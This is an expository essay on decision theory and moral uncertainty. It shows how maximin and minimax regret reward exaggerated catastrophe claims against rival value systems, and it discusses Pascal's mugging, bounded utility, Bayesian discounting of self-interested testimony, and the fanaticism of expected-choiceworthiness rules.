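# Exaggerated Catastrophe Claims as a Means of Excluding Rival Value Systems from the Future

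## How worst-case rules reward exaggeration

Strategic catastrophizing means exaggerating the risk that a rival's values could lead to disaster, in order to benefit from the rival's exclusion. The subject belongs partly to decision theory, the study of choice under uncertainty, and partly to a newer philosophical literature on who should control the long-term future. The two are connected because some decision rules rank options by how badly they could turn out and give little or no weight to how likely that is. Under such a worst-case rule, a person can win a dispute by describing a frightening enough outcome, even with no evidence for it.

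### Dividing a very large future

A value system is a set of views about what is good or right, together with the people or agents who would act on those views. Its share of the future is the resources and influence it would control in the long run. If people ever settle other galaxies, there may be enough resources that groups with different values don't have to fight over them. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) describes a scenario in which most people turn the Milky Way into a pleasant, common-sense utopia while a small group of total utilitarians, who want as much wellbeing as possible, takes every other galaxy within reach, so that each side gets nearly everything it wanted.

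Bargains of this sort already exist on a small scale. *Moral Trade* (Ord, 2015) describes one between two friends. Victoria is a vegetarian for the animals' sake, and Paul eats meat but gives a tenth of his income to fight global poverty. Victoria offers to start giving 1 percent of her income to the poor if Paul stops eating meat, and he accepts. Each now thinks the world is better than it was. Ord calls this moral trade, and it was possible only because the two disagree about morality.

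Some value systems might use their share of the future to do terrible things, so the others may wish to exclude them by denying them any share or any part in deciding how to divide it. The others could then make the mistake of admitting a value system they should have shut out (wrongful inclusion) or shutting out one that deserved a share (wrongful exclusion). Either mistake can be enormous. Forethought points out that on many moral views bad things weigh more than good ones, so a small fraction of the future's resources, badly used, could outweigh most of the good in the rest. But in the same essay it warns that a majority could ban things it cares little about and a minority prizes, and that when only a few people hold power, the correct moral view is less likely to be among theirs. Wrongful exclusion may therefore remove the group that was right. It is also harder to notice than wrongful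 inclusion, because nobody can count the good that the excluded group would have done.

### Three rules and one decision

Suppose a decision-maker, perhaps a future assembly, must include or exclude group B, which may turn out to be a good neighbour or a bad one. The numbers below measure how good the future is, in arbitrary units. The credences are the decision-maker's degrees of belief, from 0 to 1.

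| State | Credence | Include B | Exclude B | Regret of including | Regret of excluding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B is a good neighbour | 3/8 | +10 | −20 | 0 | 30 |
| B is a bad neighbour | 5/8 | −10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, Manski (2026) sets out the three best-known ways to choose in such a case. Here, $w(c,s)$ is the value of choice $c$ if the true state of the world is $s$.

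Maximizing expected value means choosing the option with the largest sum of results, each weighted by the credence in its state, $\pi(s)$: $\max_c \sum_s \pi(s)\,w(c,s)$. Including B has an expected value of −2.5 and excluding B has one of −7.5, so inclusion is better by 5.

Maximin ignores the credences and picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad: $\max_c \min_s w(c,s)$. The worst outcome of including B is −10 and the worst outcome of excluding B is −20, so the maximin choice is also to include B.

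The regret of a choice in a given state is how much less it brings than the best available choice would have brought in that state. Minimax regret picks the option whose largest regret is smallest: $\min_c \max_s\,[\max_d w(d,s) - w(c,s)]$. If B is a good neighbour, excluding it brings −20 where including it would have brought +10, a regret of 30. The largest regret of including B is only 10, so the rule again favours including B.

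Stewart (2025), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, counts maximin and minimax regret as forms of precaution. So far, precaution and expected value agree.

### A rival speaks

Now group A, which wants B's share, tells the decision-maker that B might cause a catastrophe worth −1,000. A is an interested claimant because it gains if the decision-maker believes this catastrophe claim. The decision-maker gives the claim a credence of one in a million, but nobody can show that the catastrophe is impossible, so the table gets a third row, with −1,000 if B is in and 0 if B is out.

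Under maximin, the choice now switches to excluding B, because the worst outcome of including B is −1,000 and the worst outcome of excluding it is −20. A claimed a larger loss than it needed to, since any loss above 20 would have been enough. Maximin also ignores the credence, so one in a trillion would have worked just as well.

Minimax regret also turns against B, but at a higher claimed loss. Including B in the catastrophe state carries a regret equal to the whole claimed loss, and the rule rejects B once that loss exceeds 30. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, some writers prefer minimax regret to maximin because it gives some weight to the benefits that precaution gives up. It does, and in this example that weight raises the threshold by ten units. This offers little protection against exaggeration, since a claimant willing to claim a loss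 of 21 is unlikely to stop at claiming 31.

Under expected value, a one-in-a-million chance of losing 1,000 reduces the advantage of including B by only about 0.001, from 5 to a little under 4.999. To change the decision, A would have to claim a loss of about 5 million. Expected value therefore protects against exaggeration much better than a worst-case rule does, but only up to a point. If the credence stays at one in a million whatever figure A names, A can exclude B by naming 6 million. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging.

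Decision theorists call a rule strategy-proof if nobody can gain by reporting something other than what they believe. Maximin and minimax regret stop being strategy-proof once parties with a stake in the decision can add scenarios to it. A claimant who says a rival's values would lead to catastrophe loses nothing by making the claim, gains the rival's share if it succeeds, and would do no better with a more moderate claim.

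Defenders of maximin can fairly reply that they never meant it to apply to any scenario someone proposes. Manski says the list of possible states is subjective but should rest on plausible theory and available data rather than be arbitrary. *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (Sunstein 2024) discusses the best-known defence, by the philosopher Stephen Gardiner, who built on John Rawls. In Gardiner's example, one option leads to either $100 or getting shot, the other leads to either $50 or a slap on the wrist, and nobody knows the odds. Choosing the second option seems only sensible. Gardiner thinks maximin is reasonable in such cases, where reliable probabilities are missing, the chooser cares little about the gains given up, the rejected option could have an unacceptable outcome, and the threats considered are realistic.

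The choice about B perhaps fits the condition on probabilities quite well. Nobody has measured a figure like one in a million for something that might happen across galaxies. Sunstein, who defends the idea that some probabilities are unknown, gives as an example the chance that a hundred million people will be alive in 10,000 years. The choice fits the condition on gains given up badly, because no option is safe without risking a large loss. Gardiner's cautious option ends at worst in a slap on the wrist, while excluding B can end at −20, with a whole value system gone from the future.

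The remaining requirement, that threats be realistic, has to do most of the screening. It would exclude A's story. But Sunstein points out that anyone who dismisses an outcome as unrealistic has already judged its probability, so a rule designed for people who have no probabilities needs at least a rough one before it can be applied. In practice somebody has to set an evidence threshold, meaning the proof a catastrophe claim must have before the rule takes any account of it, and the outcome of a contest between rivals will depend mostly on where that person sets it. Sunstein concludes that maximin makes most sense when one option's worst case is far worse than the other's and little is lost by avoiding it, so a claimant with a stake in the decision will work hard to make every case look like that.

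### B answers

B has two possible replies. The obvious one is to tell the decision-maker that A, too, might cause a loss of 1,000. If A's case otherwise looked like B's, maximin now excludes A as well. The same can happen with more than two groups. If ten value systems want a share of the future and each has one rival willing to make up a similar accusation, all ten are excluded. Then either nobody gets a share, or the future goes to the decision-maker, who therefore had an interest in the result from the start.

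Regulators know this pattern. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), Sunstein complained that a strong precautionary principle gives no direction, since action, inaction and everything in between carry some risk and the principle forbids all of them. He adds in his later article that a society that faces 10, 20 or 1,000 possible catastrophes of unknown probability, and spends heavily to remove even one of them, may have nothing left for lesser dangers that are almost certain to arrive. Excluding value systems has a similar drawback, since each exclusion risks another −20 and accusers lose nothing by making the accusations that prompt it.

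B can also reply that excluding it could be even worse. It might claim that only its people would know how to head off some later disaster, so shutting them out could bring −2,000. Since −1,000 is the better of the two worst cases, maximin now favors letting B back in. A can then raise its claim to −3,000 and B can answer with −4,000, so the decision goes to whoever speaks last. In *Worst-Case Thinking Makes Us Nuts, Not Safe*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2010) argues that worst-case thinking in public debate has the same weakness, because it can support any position or its opposite: a nuclear power plant might melt down, but without the plant the country might run short of power and collapse into anarchy. He adds that such thinking suits lazy or biased people, who can use it to sound cogent without understanding the issue.

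Minimax regret lets B gain by exaggerating benefits as well as disasters. Under maximin, B gains nothing by promising large benefits, because the rule depends only on worst outcomes. Regret, however, is measured against the best available choice, so B can claim that including it might bring +3,000 where excluding it would bring 0. Excluding B would then carry a regret of 3,000, even without a catastrophe.

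Capping the claimed losses does not fix either rule. If the decision-maker refuses to record any loss greater than 1,000, both sides will claim exactly 1,000, and maximin ends in a tie. The worst outcomes the decision-maker had listed before either rival spoke, −10 and −20, stopped affecting the maximin calculation as soon as the claimed losses exceeded them.

Expected value is again less vulnerable to exaggeration. If the decision-maker gives A's 1,000 and B's 2,000 the same credence of one in a million, the two stories shift the balance by only 0.001 in B's favour, and the original advantage of 5 still determines the choice. Some people hope that wild stories on opposite sides will always cancel out in this way, but that depends on giving them similar credences, and a group with better storytellers might win more credence for its story.

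### Four kinds of catastrophe claim

Four quite different kinds of speaker could have told the decision-maker that B might cause a loss of 1,000, and not all of them would be lying. Treating A as a liar and punishing lying may therefore not solve the problem.

One is lying. A does not believe the story and tells it to get B's share.

Exaggeration can also be sincere, when A believes the story because it is convenient. There is good evidence that people do this. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2022), in *Self-Persuasion*, studied international debating competitions, where the organisers randomly assign each team a side. The debaters came to hold factual beliefs that favoured their side and grew more confident in its position. Since the sides were random, the debaters' earlier opinions cannot explain the shift. The effect was smaller than in laboratory studies, but it persisted after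 an hour of hearing the other side's arguments and when the reward for accuracy was ten times larger. A group whose share of the future depends on the argument has a stronger motive to persuade itself than these debaters, who had only a debate at stake. Such a group would pass any test of honesty that the decision-maker set, so penalties for lying would not affect it.

A's warning may also be true because B really is dangerous. Asbestos is the standard example of a danger that people were warned about and ignored. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, regulators disregarded possible harms of this kind, such as lung disease from asbestos, because nobody had yet proved the causal link, and proof often came too late to prevent severe damage. A's motives do not help identify a true warning. A firm selling some other insulation would have profited from a warning about asbestos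 and would still have been right.

The last speaker is making a threat, and B is the more likely speaker here. B says that its exclusion will bring −2,000 because B will cause that outcome itself. This need not be an exaggeration, and an evidence threshold may not exclude it, since B can supply the evidence by showing that it has the means. Forethought distinguishes threats from trade by their effect on the other party, who may well think that a threat makes the world worse whether or not anyone gives in to it. The distinction is not always sharp. Ord admits that moral trade could tempt a man who cares nothing for animals to start eating meat in the hope that somebody will pay him to stop.

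One could ignore catastrophe claims altogether. The table then returns to its first two rows, B is included, and A gains nothing by making them. This fully protects the decision against lies and sincere exaggeration. It may also discourage threats, since a threat that cannot change the decision has little point, but it offers no protection against a B that would carry one out anyway.

A decision-maker who ignores catastrophe claims will also ignore true warnings. Suppose A has evidence good enough to raise the credence in a loss of 1,000 from one in a million to one in ten. Including B is then worse than excluding it by about 95 in expectation, but this decision-maker includes B anyway. The expected loss from this wrongful inclusion is far larger than the 5 units at stake before A spoke. The break-even credence is roughly one in 200, so an honest A has to move the decision-maker from one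 in a million to above that level, and only evidence should be able to do it. A good rule for exclusion would allow this while ensuring that A gains nothing merely by claiming a larger loss. It is much less clear whether any rule can do both.

Churches, courts and trade bodies have all had to decide which feared harms to act on. Three questions help compare how they did it. Did the rule require a harm to be imaginable, probable, or already on its way? Who made the claims, and did they stand to gain? Did anything limit the claims, such as a standard of proof or a penalty for being wrong? In the example of A and B, maximin required only that the harm be possible, a rival made the claim, and nothing limited the size of the harm claimed.

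## Pascal's mugging: a claim that outgrows doubt

Under expected value, B was safe only until A claimed a loss of about 5 million, because the decision-maker's credence stayed at one in a million however large the claimed loss was. The natural answer is to doubt larger claims more. Pascal's mugging is a thought experiment about whether doubt can grow fast enough to offset the size of the claims. It is named after Blaise Pascal, who argued in the seventeenth century that a chance of an infinite reward is reason enough to believe in God, but it requires only finite numbers.

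### The mugger's arithmetic

In *Pascal's Mugging*, Yudkowsky (2007) imagined a stranger who threatens to use magic powers to simulate and kill $3\uparrow\uparrow\uparrow\uparrow 3$ people unless paid five dollars. In this notation, each extra arrow repeats the operation before it. $3\uparrow\uparrow 3$ is about 7.6 trillion, and $3\uparrow\uparrow\uparrow 3$, which has one arrow fewer than the mugger's number, is a tower of exponents 7.6 trillion threes high.

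Yudkowsky asked how an AI would respond if it gave simpler hypotheses more credence and acted on the result of its calculation, whatever that was. In the usual version of that idea, credence halves with every extra bit (binary digit) needed to state a hypothesis, so 20 extra bits make it about a million times less credible. But adding an arrow takes only a few bits, and it increases the number of victims by far more than it lowers the credence.

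*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) retells the story with smaller numbers and a mugger who has forgotten his gun. The mugger asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to bring back ten times its value tomorrow. Pascal puts the chance of that at one in 1,000, so the mugger offers 2,000 times the value. Pascal replies, sensibly, that he finds a promise of 20,000 livres much harder to believe than a promise of 100, so up to this point his doubt has grown as fast as the promised reward.

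The mugger then says that he comes from the Seventh Dimension and can grant any finite amount of happy life. He now asks Pascal instead for a single credence that he would keep a promise of any size. Pascal says one in 10 quadrillion, or $10^{-16}$. Pascal values the money in his wallet at one happy day, so a promise of 10 quadrillion days would be an even trade. The mugger promises 1,000 quadrillion. Pascal's expected gain is $10^{-16}\times 10^{18}-1=99$ days, so he hands over the wallet.

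Pascal's mistake, if he made one, was to settle on a credence before he heard the promise. In a sequel to the dialogue, Hiller and Hasan (2023), in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, let him try something better. He offers a credence that shrinks with the number of days promised, $x$:

$$\frac{1}{10^6\,(x+1000)}$$

The expected gain from any promise now stays below a millionth of a day. The mugger then introduces his boss, who says that whenever he promises $x$ days, $2^x$ colleagues will silently promise the same. The total expected gain again grows without limit. Pascal can pick a steeper formula, but the mugger points out that Pascal's only reason for it is that he wants to keep his wallet.

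An early commenter on Yudkowsky's essay noticed that this rewards exaggeration. Someone who really could destroy a vast population, and would demand five dollars not to, would do better to claim ten or a hundred times as many victims and demand ten dollars.

### A mugging without magic

Balfour (2021), in *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, moves the scene to a pub, where a stranger asks one of Pascal's descendants to buy him a pint. The stranger says that a secret organisation is about to release a disease that will wipe out humanity, which the descendant gives a one in a billion chance of being true. The stranger adds that the brewery also develops vaccines, and that it needs another £2 towards its electricity bill to finish the one that could stop the plague. The descendant gives this a one in a million chance if the plague is real, so the whole story has a one in a quadrillion chance. But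 the Earth should stay habitable for about a billion years, and published estimates suggest that ten quadrillion people could live on it in that time, so buying the pint saves ten lives in expectation.

Pascal objects that humanity has a 99 percent chance of dying out in some other way before the billion years are up. This cuts the expected benefit from ten lives to a tenth of a life, which is still worth far more than the price of a pint of beer.

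Pascal finds the enormous number in research that he can check for himself, so this mugger doesn't have to invent one. The stranger adds only two claims, both physically possible. In *Pascal's Muggle*, a 2013 follow-up to his first essay, Yudkowsky complained that Bostrom's version was too easy to resist, because he would gladly give a random stranger's claim to magic powers less than one chance in $10^{18}$. It is harder to be that confident that a stranger's claims about a disease and an unpaid bill are false.

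A could build its case against B in the same way. Suppose it describes six steps, none of which sounds extravagant: B's doctrine hardens, a faction takes over, the faction finds a weapon, and so on. If the decision-maker gives each step a one-in-ten chance once the earlier ones have happened, their credence in the whole story is one in a million. And where everyone already agrees that galaxies are at stake, A may not need to supply the 5 million either.

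Balfour's stranger ends by telling Pascal that he will never need a mugger again. Driving to one grocery shop rather than another slightly raises the chance of hitting an envoy who was about to prevent a nuclear war, so someone who maximizes expected value has to consider the risk of extinction before buying food.

### Ceilings and cut-offs

Bostrom's Pascal admits at the start that his utility is unbounded, so 2,000 happy days are always twice as good as 1,000, however far the numbers are scaled up. With a bounded utility function, value levels off towards some ceiling $M$, so a promise with credence $p$ can never be worth more than $pM$. If the ceiling were a million happy days and the credence $10^{-16}$, the mugger's best offer would be worth $10^{-16}\times 10^{6}$, or a ten-billionth of a day.

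A ceiling creates a moral problem. With a ceiling of ten billion lives, a little more than the present population, the pint in Balfour's pub saves only a hundred-thousandth of a life. But killing ten quadrillion people is then no worse than killing ten billion, which few people who care about the long-term future could accept. In the dispute over B, any ceiling below about 5 million would stop A as long as the credence stays at one in a million, so A would try to raise the credence instead of inflating the loss. The decision-maker would also be unable to distinguish a B that would ruin one galaxy from a B that would ruin all of them, if both losses lie above the ceiling.

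Others would ignore any possibility whose probability falls below a cut-off, say one in a million. Hiller and Hasan give the standard objection that an event's probability depends on how finely the event is described. The mugger might knock Pascal out in ten seconds and one quadrillionth of a second, or in ten seconds and two quadrillionths, and so on. Each possibility is so improbable that a Pascal who checks them one at a time against the cut-off will ignore them all and stay where he is. Cut-offs also conflict with good engineering. *Most small probabilities aren't Pascalian* puts the rate of disasters such as building collapses at perhaps one per million structure-years or lower, and credits this to careful design, construction and maintenance. In a country with ten million buildings, even that rate means ten collapses a year, and there would be more if engineers ignored such small probabilities.

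A cut-off removes the wildest stories about B, but A can still use stories just above it. If the cut-off is one in a million, A needs only a story that the decision-maker gives a probability of two in a million, with a claimed loss of about 2.5 million. Both sides would also exploit the objection about description. A would group together all the ways B might go wrong so that their total probability exceeds the cut-off. B would ask the decision-maker to divide the risk into separate routes to disaster until each falls below it. Whoever chooses the description would therefore largely determine the outcome, and a truly dangerous B could be let through.

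### Doubt that grows with the claim

The economist Robin Hanson proposed a principled reason why credence should fall as the claimed number of people rises. If $N$ people exist, only a handful can decide the fate of all $N$. Before looking at any evidence, a person should therefore assign a probability of roughly $1/N$ to being one of them. The expected number of lives at stake is then about $N\times 1/N=1$, and the mugger gains nothing by raising $N$.

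Yudkowsky examines this penalty in *Pascal's Muggle*, whose title refers to a person who can't believe in magic even while watching it. In the essay, a mugger offers to save a googolplex of lives (1 followed by $10^{100}$ zeros) and then tears open the sky to prove his powers. The Muggle still refuses the offer, because no evidence a human brain could take in would overcome odds of a googolplex to one. He later rejects a colleague's well-confirmed theory of dark energy because it would let humanity's descendants create a googolplex of people.

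Yudkowsky found a partial solution that makes the response depend on the strength of the evidence rather than the size of the claim, which is what the decision-maker judging B would want. If the hole in the sky is a billion times likelier when the mugger is telling the truth, the expected number of lives rises from one to a billion, and the listener should pay. Yudkowsky was still uneasy about handing over five dollars while almost certain that it would do no good. A comment on *Tactics against antipascal mugging* also notes that the penalty counts people, so a mugger can avoid it by threatening one person with enormously intense suffering.

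The penalty does little to protect B. Yudkowsky estimates, very loosely, that the reachable universe could support $10^{80}$ centuries of life, and that about $10^{11}$ humans have lived so far. The prior probability of being among those early few, on whom so much depends, is around $10^{-68}$. Overcoming that prior takes about 226 bits of evidence, and anyone who looks around and sees the Earth has far more. An assembly dividing up the galaxies has therefore already accepted that its choice affects a huge number of lives. Pascal's mugger has to persuade him that everything depends on whether he hands over his wallet in this alley. A claims no such special power, and only predicts what B will do with a share that the assembly is about to hand out anyway.

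In GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell, which evaluates charities, suggests treating a claim as a noisy measurement. Suppose experience has taught someone that the value of actions is normally distributed around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. Now a stranger claims that an action is worth $X$, but the estimate is so rough that its error also has a standard deviation of $X$. Bayes' rule averages the two, weighting each by the inverse of its variance:

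$$\frac{X\cdot\frac{1}{X^2}}{1+\frac{1}{X^2}}=\frac{X}{X^2+1}$$

A claim of 1 is worth 0.5 after the adjustment, a claim of 10 is worth about 0.1, and a claim of 1,000 is worth about 0.001. Exaggerating therefore makes a claim worth less, which doesn't happen under a ceiling, a cut-off or Hanson's penalty. In *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell, 2022), a friend gives Pascal somewhat similar advice, to allow for mistakes in his estimates of expected utility.

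The result depends heavily on using a normal distribution as the prior. *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity*, a 2013 reply, calculates that such a prior makes a value ten standard deviations from the average about $10^{22}$ times less likely than the average itself. It argues that nothing in our experience justifies all but ruling out extreme outcomes in this way. It also describes a case with vast stakes and a sober estimate, in which surveys of the sky costing about $100 million ruled out an imminent asteroid impact of the size that killed the dinosaurs.

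If the decision-maker adopts Karnofsky's formula for claims about B, A can still gain by arguing for a wider prior. Let the prior have a standard deviation of $\tau$ instead of 1. A claimed loss of $X$ is then worth $\tau^2X/(\tau^2+X^2)$, which peaks at $\tau/2$ when $X=\tau$. With $\tau=10$, A's best claim is worth 5, just enough to match B's original advantage. With $\tau=1{,}000$, it is worth 500. A would therefore stop inflating the figure and argue instead that B belongs among history's worst movements, where enormous losses are common and so the prior should be wide.

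GiveWell concedes that even for a deworming charity, nobody knows whether to start from the average deworming charity, the average health charity, or the average charity of any kind. For a value system in charge of several galaxies, there are no past cases to average. Still, the formula rightly restores the claim's weight if A brings evidence that shrinks the error.

### The opposite claim

Pascal could also refuse because the opposite story is just as good. In *Does this solve Pascal's Muggings?*, Sanjay calls this the reversal test, under which reasoning for an action should be ignored if it supports an incompatible action equally well. For example, there might be an anti-mugger who will grant Pascal 100 quadrillion units of happiness if he keeps his wallet. Hiller and Hasan defend a version of this argument modeled on the "many gods" objection to Pascal's wager. They think the mugger's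 trick is to draw attention to remote possibilities that favor handing over the wallet and leave out their counterparts that favor keeping it.

The most common objection is that the two credences have to match almost exactly. At stakes of $10^{18}$ happy days, a difference of one part in $10^{18}$ is worth one happy day, the same as the wallet. A commenter on Sanjay's post adds that the mugger's claim presumably deserves slightly more credence because the mugger actually made it, while Pascal invented the anti-mugger. Sanjay replies that he can give the anti-mugger a payoff large enough to offset any such difference. Another commenter objects that the same reasoning would let him argue against giving to an animal charity by imagining a demon who tortures everybody on Earth if he does.

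This defence works better against A than against the mugger, because B exists and its answers to A are as much real testimony as A's claims. The decision-maker should compare the support for each claim by asking whether B could have made the opposite claim with equally good support. If A has B's secret plans and B has nothing similar to show, A's warning passes this test. Checking only whether B has replied is not enough, because a dangerous B would certainly reply and a scrupulous one might refuse to make up an accusation.

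No two claims will have exactly equal support, so the reversal test has to treat some small differences as zero. In Balfour's version, Pascal wants to treat the dangers of the two grocery shops as equal because nobody could measure the difference. The stranger calls that an error, and is right by the rules of expected value. A decision-maker who uses the reversal test has decided that differences too small to defend in argument should not determine who gets a share of the future.

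### The claimant's motive as evidence

Yudkowsky's first essay also wonders whether people have an instinct to resist arguments that "anyone could make". Bayes' rule explains why that instinct would be sound. Let $D$ be the statement that B is dangerous and $C$ the event that A makes its claim. Then

$$\frac{P(D\mid C)}{P(\text{not }D\mid C)}=\frac{P(D)}{P(\text{not }D)}\times\frac{P(C\mid D)}{P(C\mid\text{not }D)}$$

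The last fraction, the likelihood ratio, measures how much the claim should change the listener's mind. If people are equally likely to make the claim whether or not it is true, the ratio is 1 and hearing it should not change the listener's belief.

Suppose A would certainly accuse B if B were dangerous, but would also do so with probability 0.9 if B were harmless, because A wants B's share. The likelihood ratio is 1/0.9, or about 1.11, so an accusation raises a credence of one in a million to 1.11 in a million, and a credence of 10 percent to 11 percent. For a loss of 1,000, the credence had to reach about one in 200 before excluding B made sense. Raising it that far from one in a million would take 81 such accusers, each judging independently, and allies who stand to divide B's share are unlikely to judge independently.

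The 0.9 covers sincere accusers as well as liars, so the decision-maker doesn't have to work out which one A is.

Testimony from someone with the opposite interest carries far more weight. Suppose a longstanding ally of B, who will lose by B's exclusion, would warn of the danger with probability 0.5 if B were dangerous and 0.0001 if B were harmless. The likelihood ratio is 5,000, so the ally's warning alone raises the credence that B is dangerous from one in a million to about one in 200.

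A claim that benefits the person making it can be evidence against itself. Hiller and Hasan point out that a being with unlimited powers would hardly bother with Pascal's wallet, so the mugger's attempt to get it is evidence that the mugger has no such powers. Something similar may hold when A accuses B of being dangerous. If a dangerous B would usually leave traces, and A has had years to look for them, then the probability of an accusation without evidence might be 0.3 if B is dangerous and 0.9 if B is harmless. Hearing such an accusation should cut the odds that B is dangerous to a third of their previous value. This reasoning is weaker for dangers so far in the future that they would leave no traces yet.

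The discount applies to A's word, and to A's documents only if A could have forged or selected them. Selection is the more likely problem, since almost any movement with 10,000 pages of writings, including a harmless B, will have produced an alarming paragraph. The decision-maker also shouldn't dismiss A permanently because most accusers are unreliable. In *Pascal's Muggle*, Yudkowsky warns against assigning people to a class of cranks and then treating everything they say as more crankery, since no evidence they produced could ever get them out of that class.

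Bayes' rule doesn't fully resolve the mugging. If the decision-maker already assigned a probability of one in a million to a loss of 6 million, expected value favoured excluding B before A made the accusation. The accusation hardly changes that probability, but it may prompt the decision-maker to consider a possibility the calculation had left out. Hiller and Hasan would have the decision-maker look for neglected possibilities on the other side too. They expect the two sides to balance in Pascal's case, but their dialogue leaves open the possibility that Pascal should take the mugger's offer if they don't balance.

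## Moral uncertainty: a theory that wins by naming higher stakes

Pascal didn't know whether the mugger would keep his promise, which is a question of fact. People can also know all the relevant facts and still be unsure what they ought to do, which philosophers call moral uncertainty. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) gives the example of Alice, who has £20 and could spend it on a meal out or on four bed nets that would protect eight children against malaria for two years. Alice knows what the money would do either way, but she doesn't know how much she owes to distant strangers. The best-known proposal for such cases weighs moral theories the way expected value weighs possible states of the world. It has a similar weakness, because a theory with almost no credence can settle the choice if the stakes are high enough on that theory.

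### A robot in a burning building

The simplest way to act under moral uncertainty is to follow the theory with the highest credence. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, illustrate the problem with this rule using someone who has 90 percent credence in utilitarianism, divided equally among ten varieties, and 10 percent in egoism. The rule tells this person to follow egoism, because each variety of utilitarianism has only 9 percent, so they may have to do something they are 90 percent sure is wrong. Choosing the option most likely to be permissible avoids that problem but ignores how serious a mistake would be.

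Maximizing expected choiceworthiness does take account of it. An option's choiceworthiness is the strength of the reasons for choosing it, according to a given theory. If $c(t)$ is the credence in theory $t$, and $t(a)$ is the choiceworthiness of action $a$ on that theory, the rule picks the action with the largest weighted sum:

$$\max_a \sum_t c(t)\,t(a)$$

MacAskill and his co-authors defend this as the default rule wherever the theories' numbers share a common scale.

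*Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2023) applies it to an imaginary firefighting robot in a smoke-filled hallway. One person has collapsed in the room on the right and will die unless the robot controls the flames there. There is a 50 percent chance that the four people who live in the room on the left are at home, and the robot has time for only one room. Under the utilitarian theory, it should go left, where it can expect to save two people instead of one. Under the deontological theory, which judges actions by duties, it has an absolute duty to the person it knows is in immediate danger. The robot has a credence of 0.99 in the utilitarian theory and 0.01 in the deontological theory.

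| | Utilitarianism (0.99) | Deontology (0.01) | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left room | −1 | −10,000 | −100.99 |
| Right room | −2 | −1,000 | −11.98 |

The robot goes right, even though it has 99 percent credence in the theory that favors going left. The two rooms differ by 9,000 on the deontological theory and by 1 on the utilitarian one, so the robot would go right even if its credence in deontology were only one in 9,000.

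Szabo and his co-authors leave open where such evaluations come from. They use the large deontological numbers to represent the force of an absolute duty, and argue that nobody can simply remove them by rescaling. In their model, credence measures how widely a society supports a theory. The 0.01 could therefore represent the support of a small party, which could itself have supplied the −10,000.

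### When a rule is fanatical

Philosophers call this problem fanaticism, or Pascalian fanaticism in its extreme form. The word here describes a decision rule, not violent or dogmatic believers. Szabo and colleagues were the first to define it mathematically.

Let $F_y$ be the theories already under consideration, with their credences, and let $A$ be the set of available actions. Adding some new theories, $F_d$, produces a larger set $F$, with all the credences rescaled to sum to 1. The newcomers dominate under a rule $f$ if

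$$f(F,A)=f(F_d,A)\neq f(F_y,A)$$

In words, the rule ranks the actions just as it would if the newcomers were the only theories, and the older theories alone would have produced a different ranking. For any $k$ between 0 and 0.5, a rule is $k$-fanatical if, for every $F_y$ and every $A$, there are newcomers that dominate and whose total credence is no more than $k$:

$$\sum_{t\in F_d}c(t)\le k$$

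A rule is Pascalian if this holds for every such $k$, however small.

Their first theorem is that maximizing expected choiceworthiness is Pascalian. Suppose a new theory has credence $k$. List the actions in any order that doesn't end with the older theories' favourite, and let the new theory give the $i$-th action a value of $i\,m/k$. The rule multiplies this value by $k$, so the credence cancels out and leaves $i\,m$, which outweighs the older theories if $m$ is large enough. If those theories alone gave the robot −1 for the left room and −2 for the right, $m=5$ would be enough. A theory with a credence of 0.01 could then send the robot right by assigning 500 to the left room and 1,000 to the right. With a credence of one in a million, the values would be 5 million and 10 million.

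MacAskill and his co-authors reply that ordinary expected value theory has the same problem with tiny probabilities of enormous goods, and that whatever solves it there will probably also work for moral uncertainty. They admit that nobody has found a wholly satisfactory solution. They also refuse to give extreme theories a credence of zero, because no later evidence could then raise it.

Maximin is also Pascalian, and the new theory can determine the choice even more easily. It only has to rate every action below the worst value on the older theories and give its lowest rating to the action those theories rank highest. For the robot, values of −4 for the left room and −3 for the right would be enough, whatever the credence in the new theory. This works only for pessimistic theories, so a theory that assigned the rooms 1,000 and 2,000 would have no effect.

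A few extreme values can distort an average, and Szabo and his co-authors borrow two remedies from statistics. The $k$-trimmed mean sorts the theories by how they rate an action, drops theories from the bottom until dropping another would remove more than $k$ of the credence, does the same at the top, and adds up the weighted values of the rest. With $k=0.1$, deontology is dropped and the remaining values are −1 and −2, so the robot goes left. They prove that this rule is not fanatical when the new theories have a total credence of $k$ or less, but is fanatical above that. If one theory previously held all the credence, new theories with a total of at most $k$ are always discarded. A single new theory with more than $k$ can't be discarded, so raising its stakes can still change the choice, as it could under the ordinary mean.

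The weighted median goes further, rating each action at the value with at most half the credence below it and at most half above it. Szabo and his co-authors prove that the weighted median is not $k$-fanatical for any $k$ under 0.5. A theory with more than half the credence always determines the median, so the other theories cannot override it.

The guarantee is slightly weaker than it sounds. If two large theories with equal credence recommend opposite actions, a third theory with a credence of 0.01 can still decide between them, which Szabo et al. regard as a reasonable way to break a tie. But even then, changing the small theory's −10,000 to −10 million gives it no more influence, because the median depends on which values lie above and below it, not how far away they are.

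### What the median ignores

Suppose a decision-maker has 51 percent credence in theories that mildly favor including B, with inclusion worth 0 and exclusion worth −1. The other 49 percent is in theories on which B's way of life is a moral catastrophe, with inclusion worth −1,000,000 and exclusion worth 0. The expected choiceworthiness is −490,000 for including B and about −0.5 for excluding it. The median values are 0 for inclusion and −1 for exclusion, so choosing by the median includes B. If the catastrophe theories are right, that choice leads to a catastrophe in order to avoid a loss of 1. If credence in them rose by two points, the median would favor exclusion, even if inclusion were worth only −2 on those theories.

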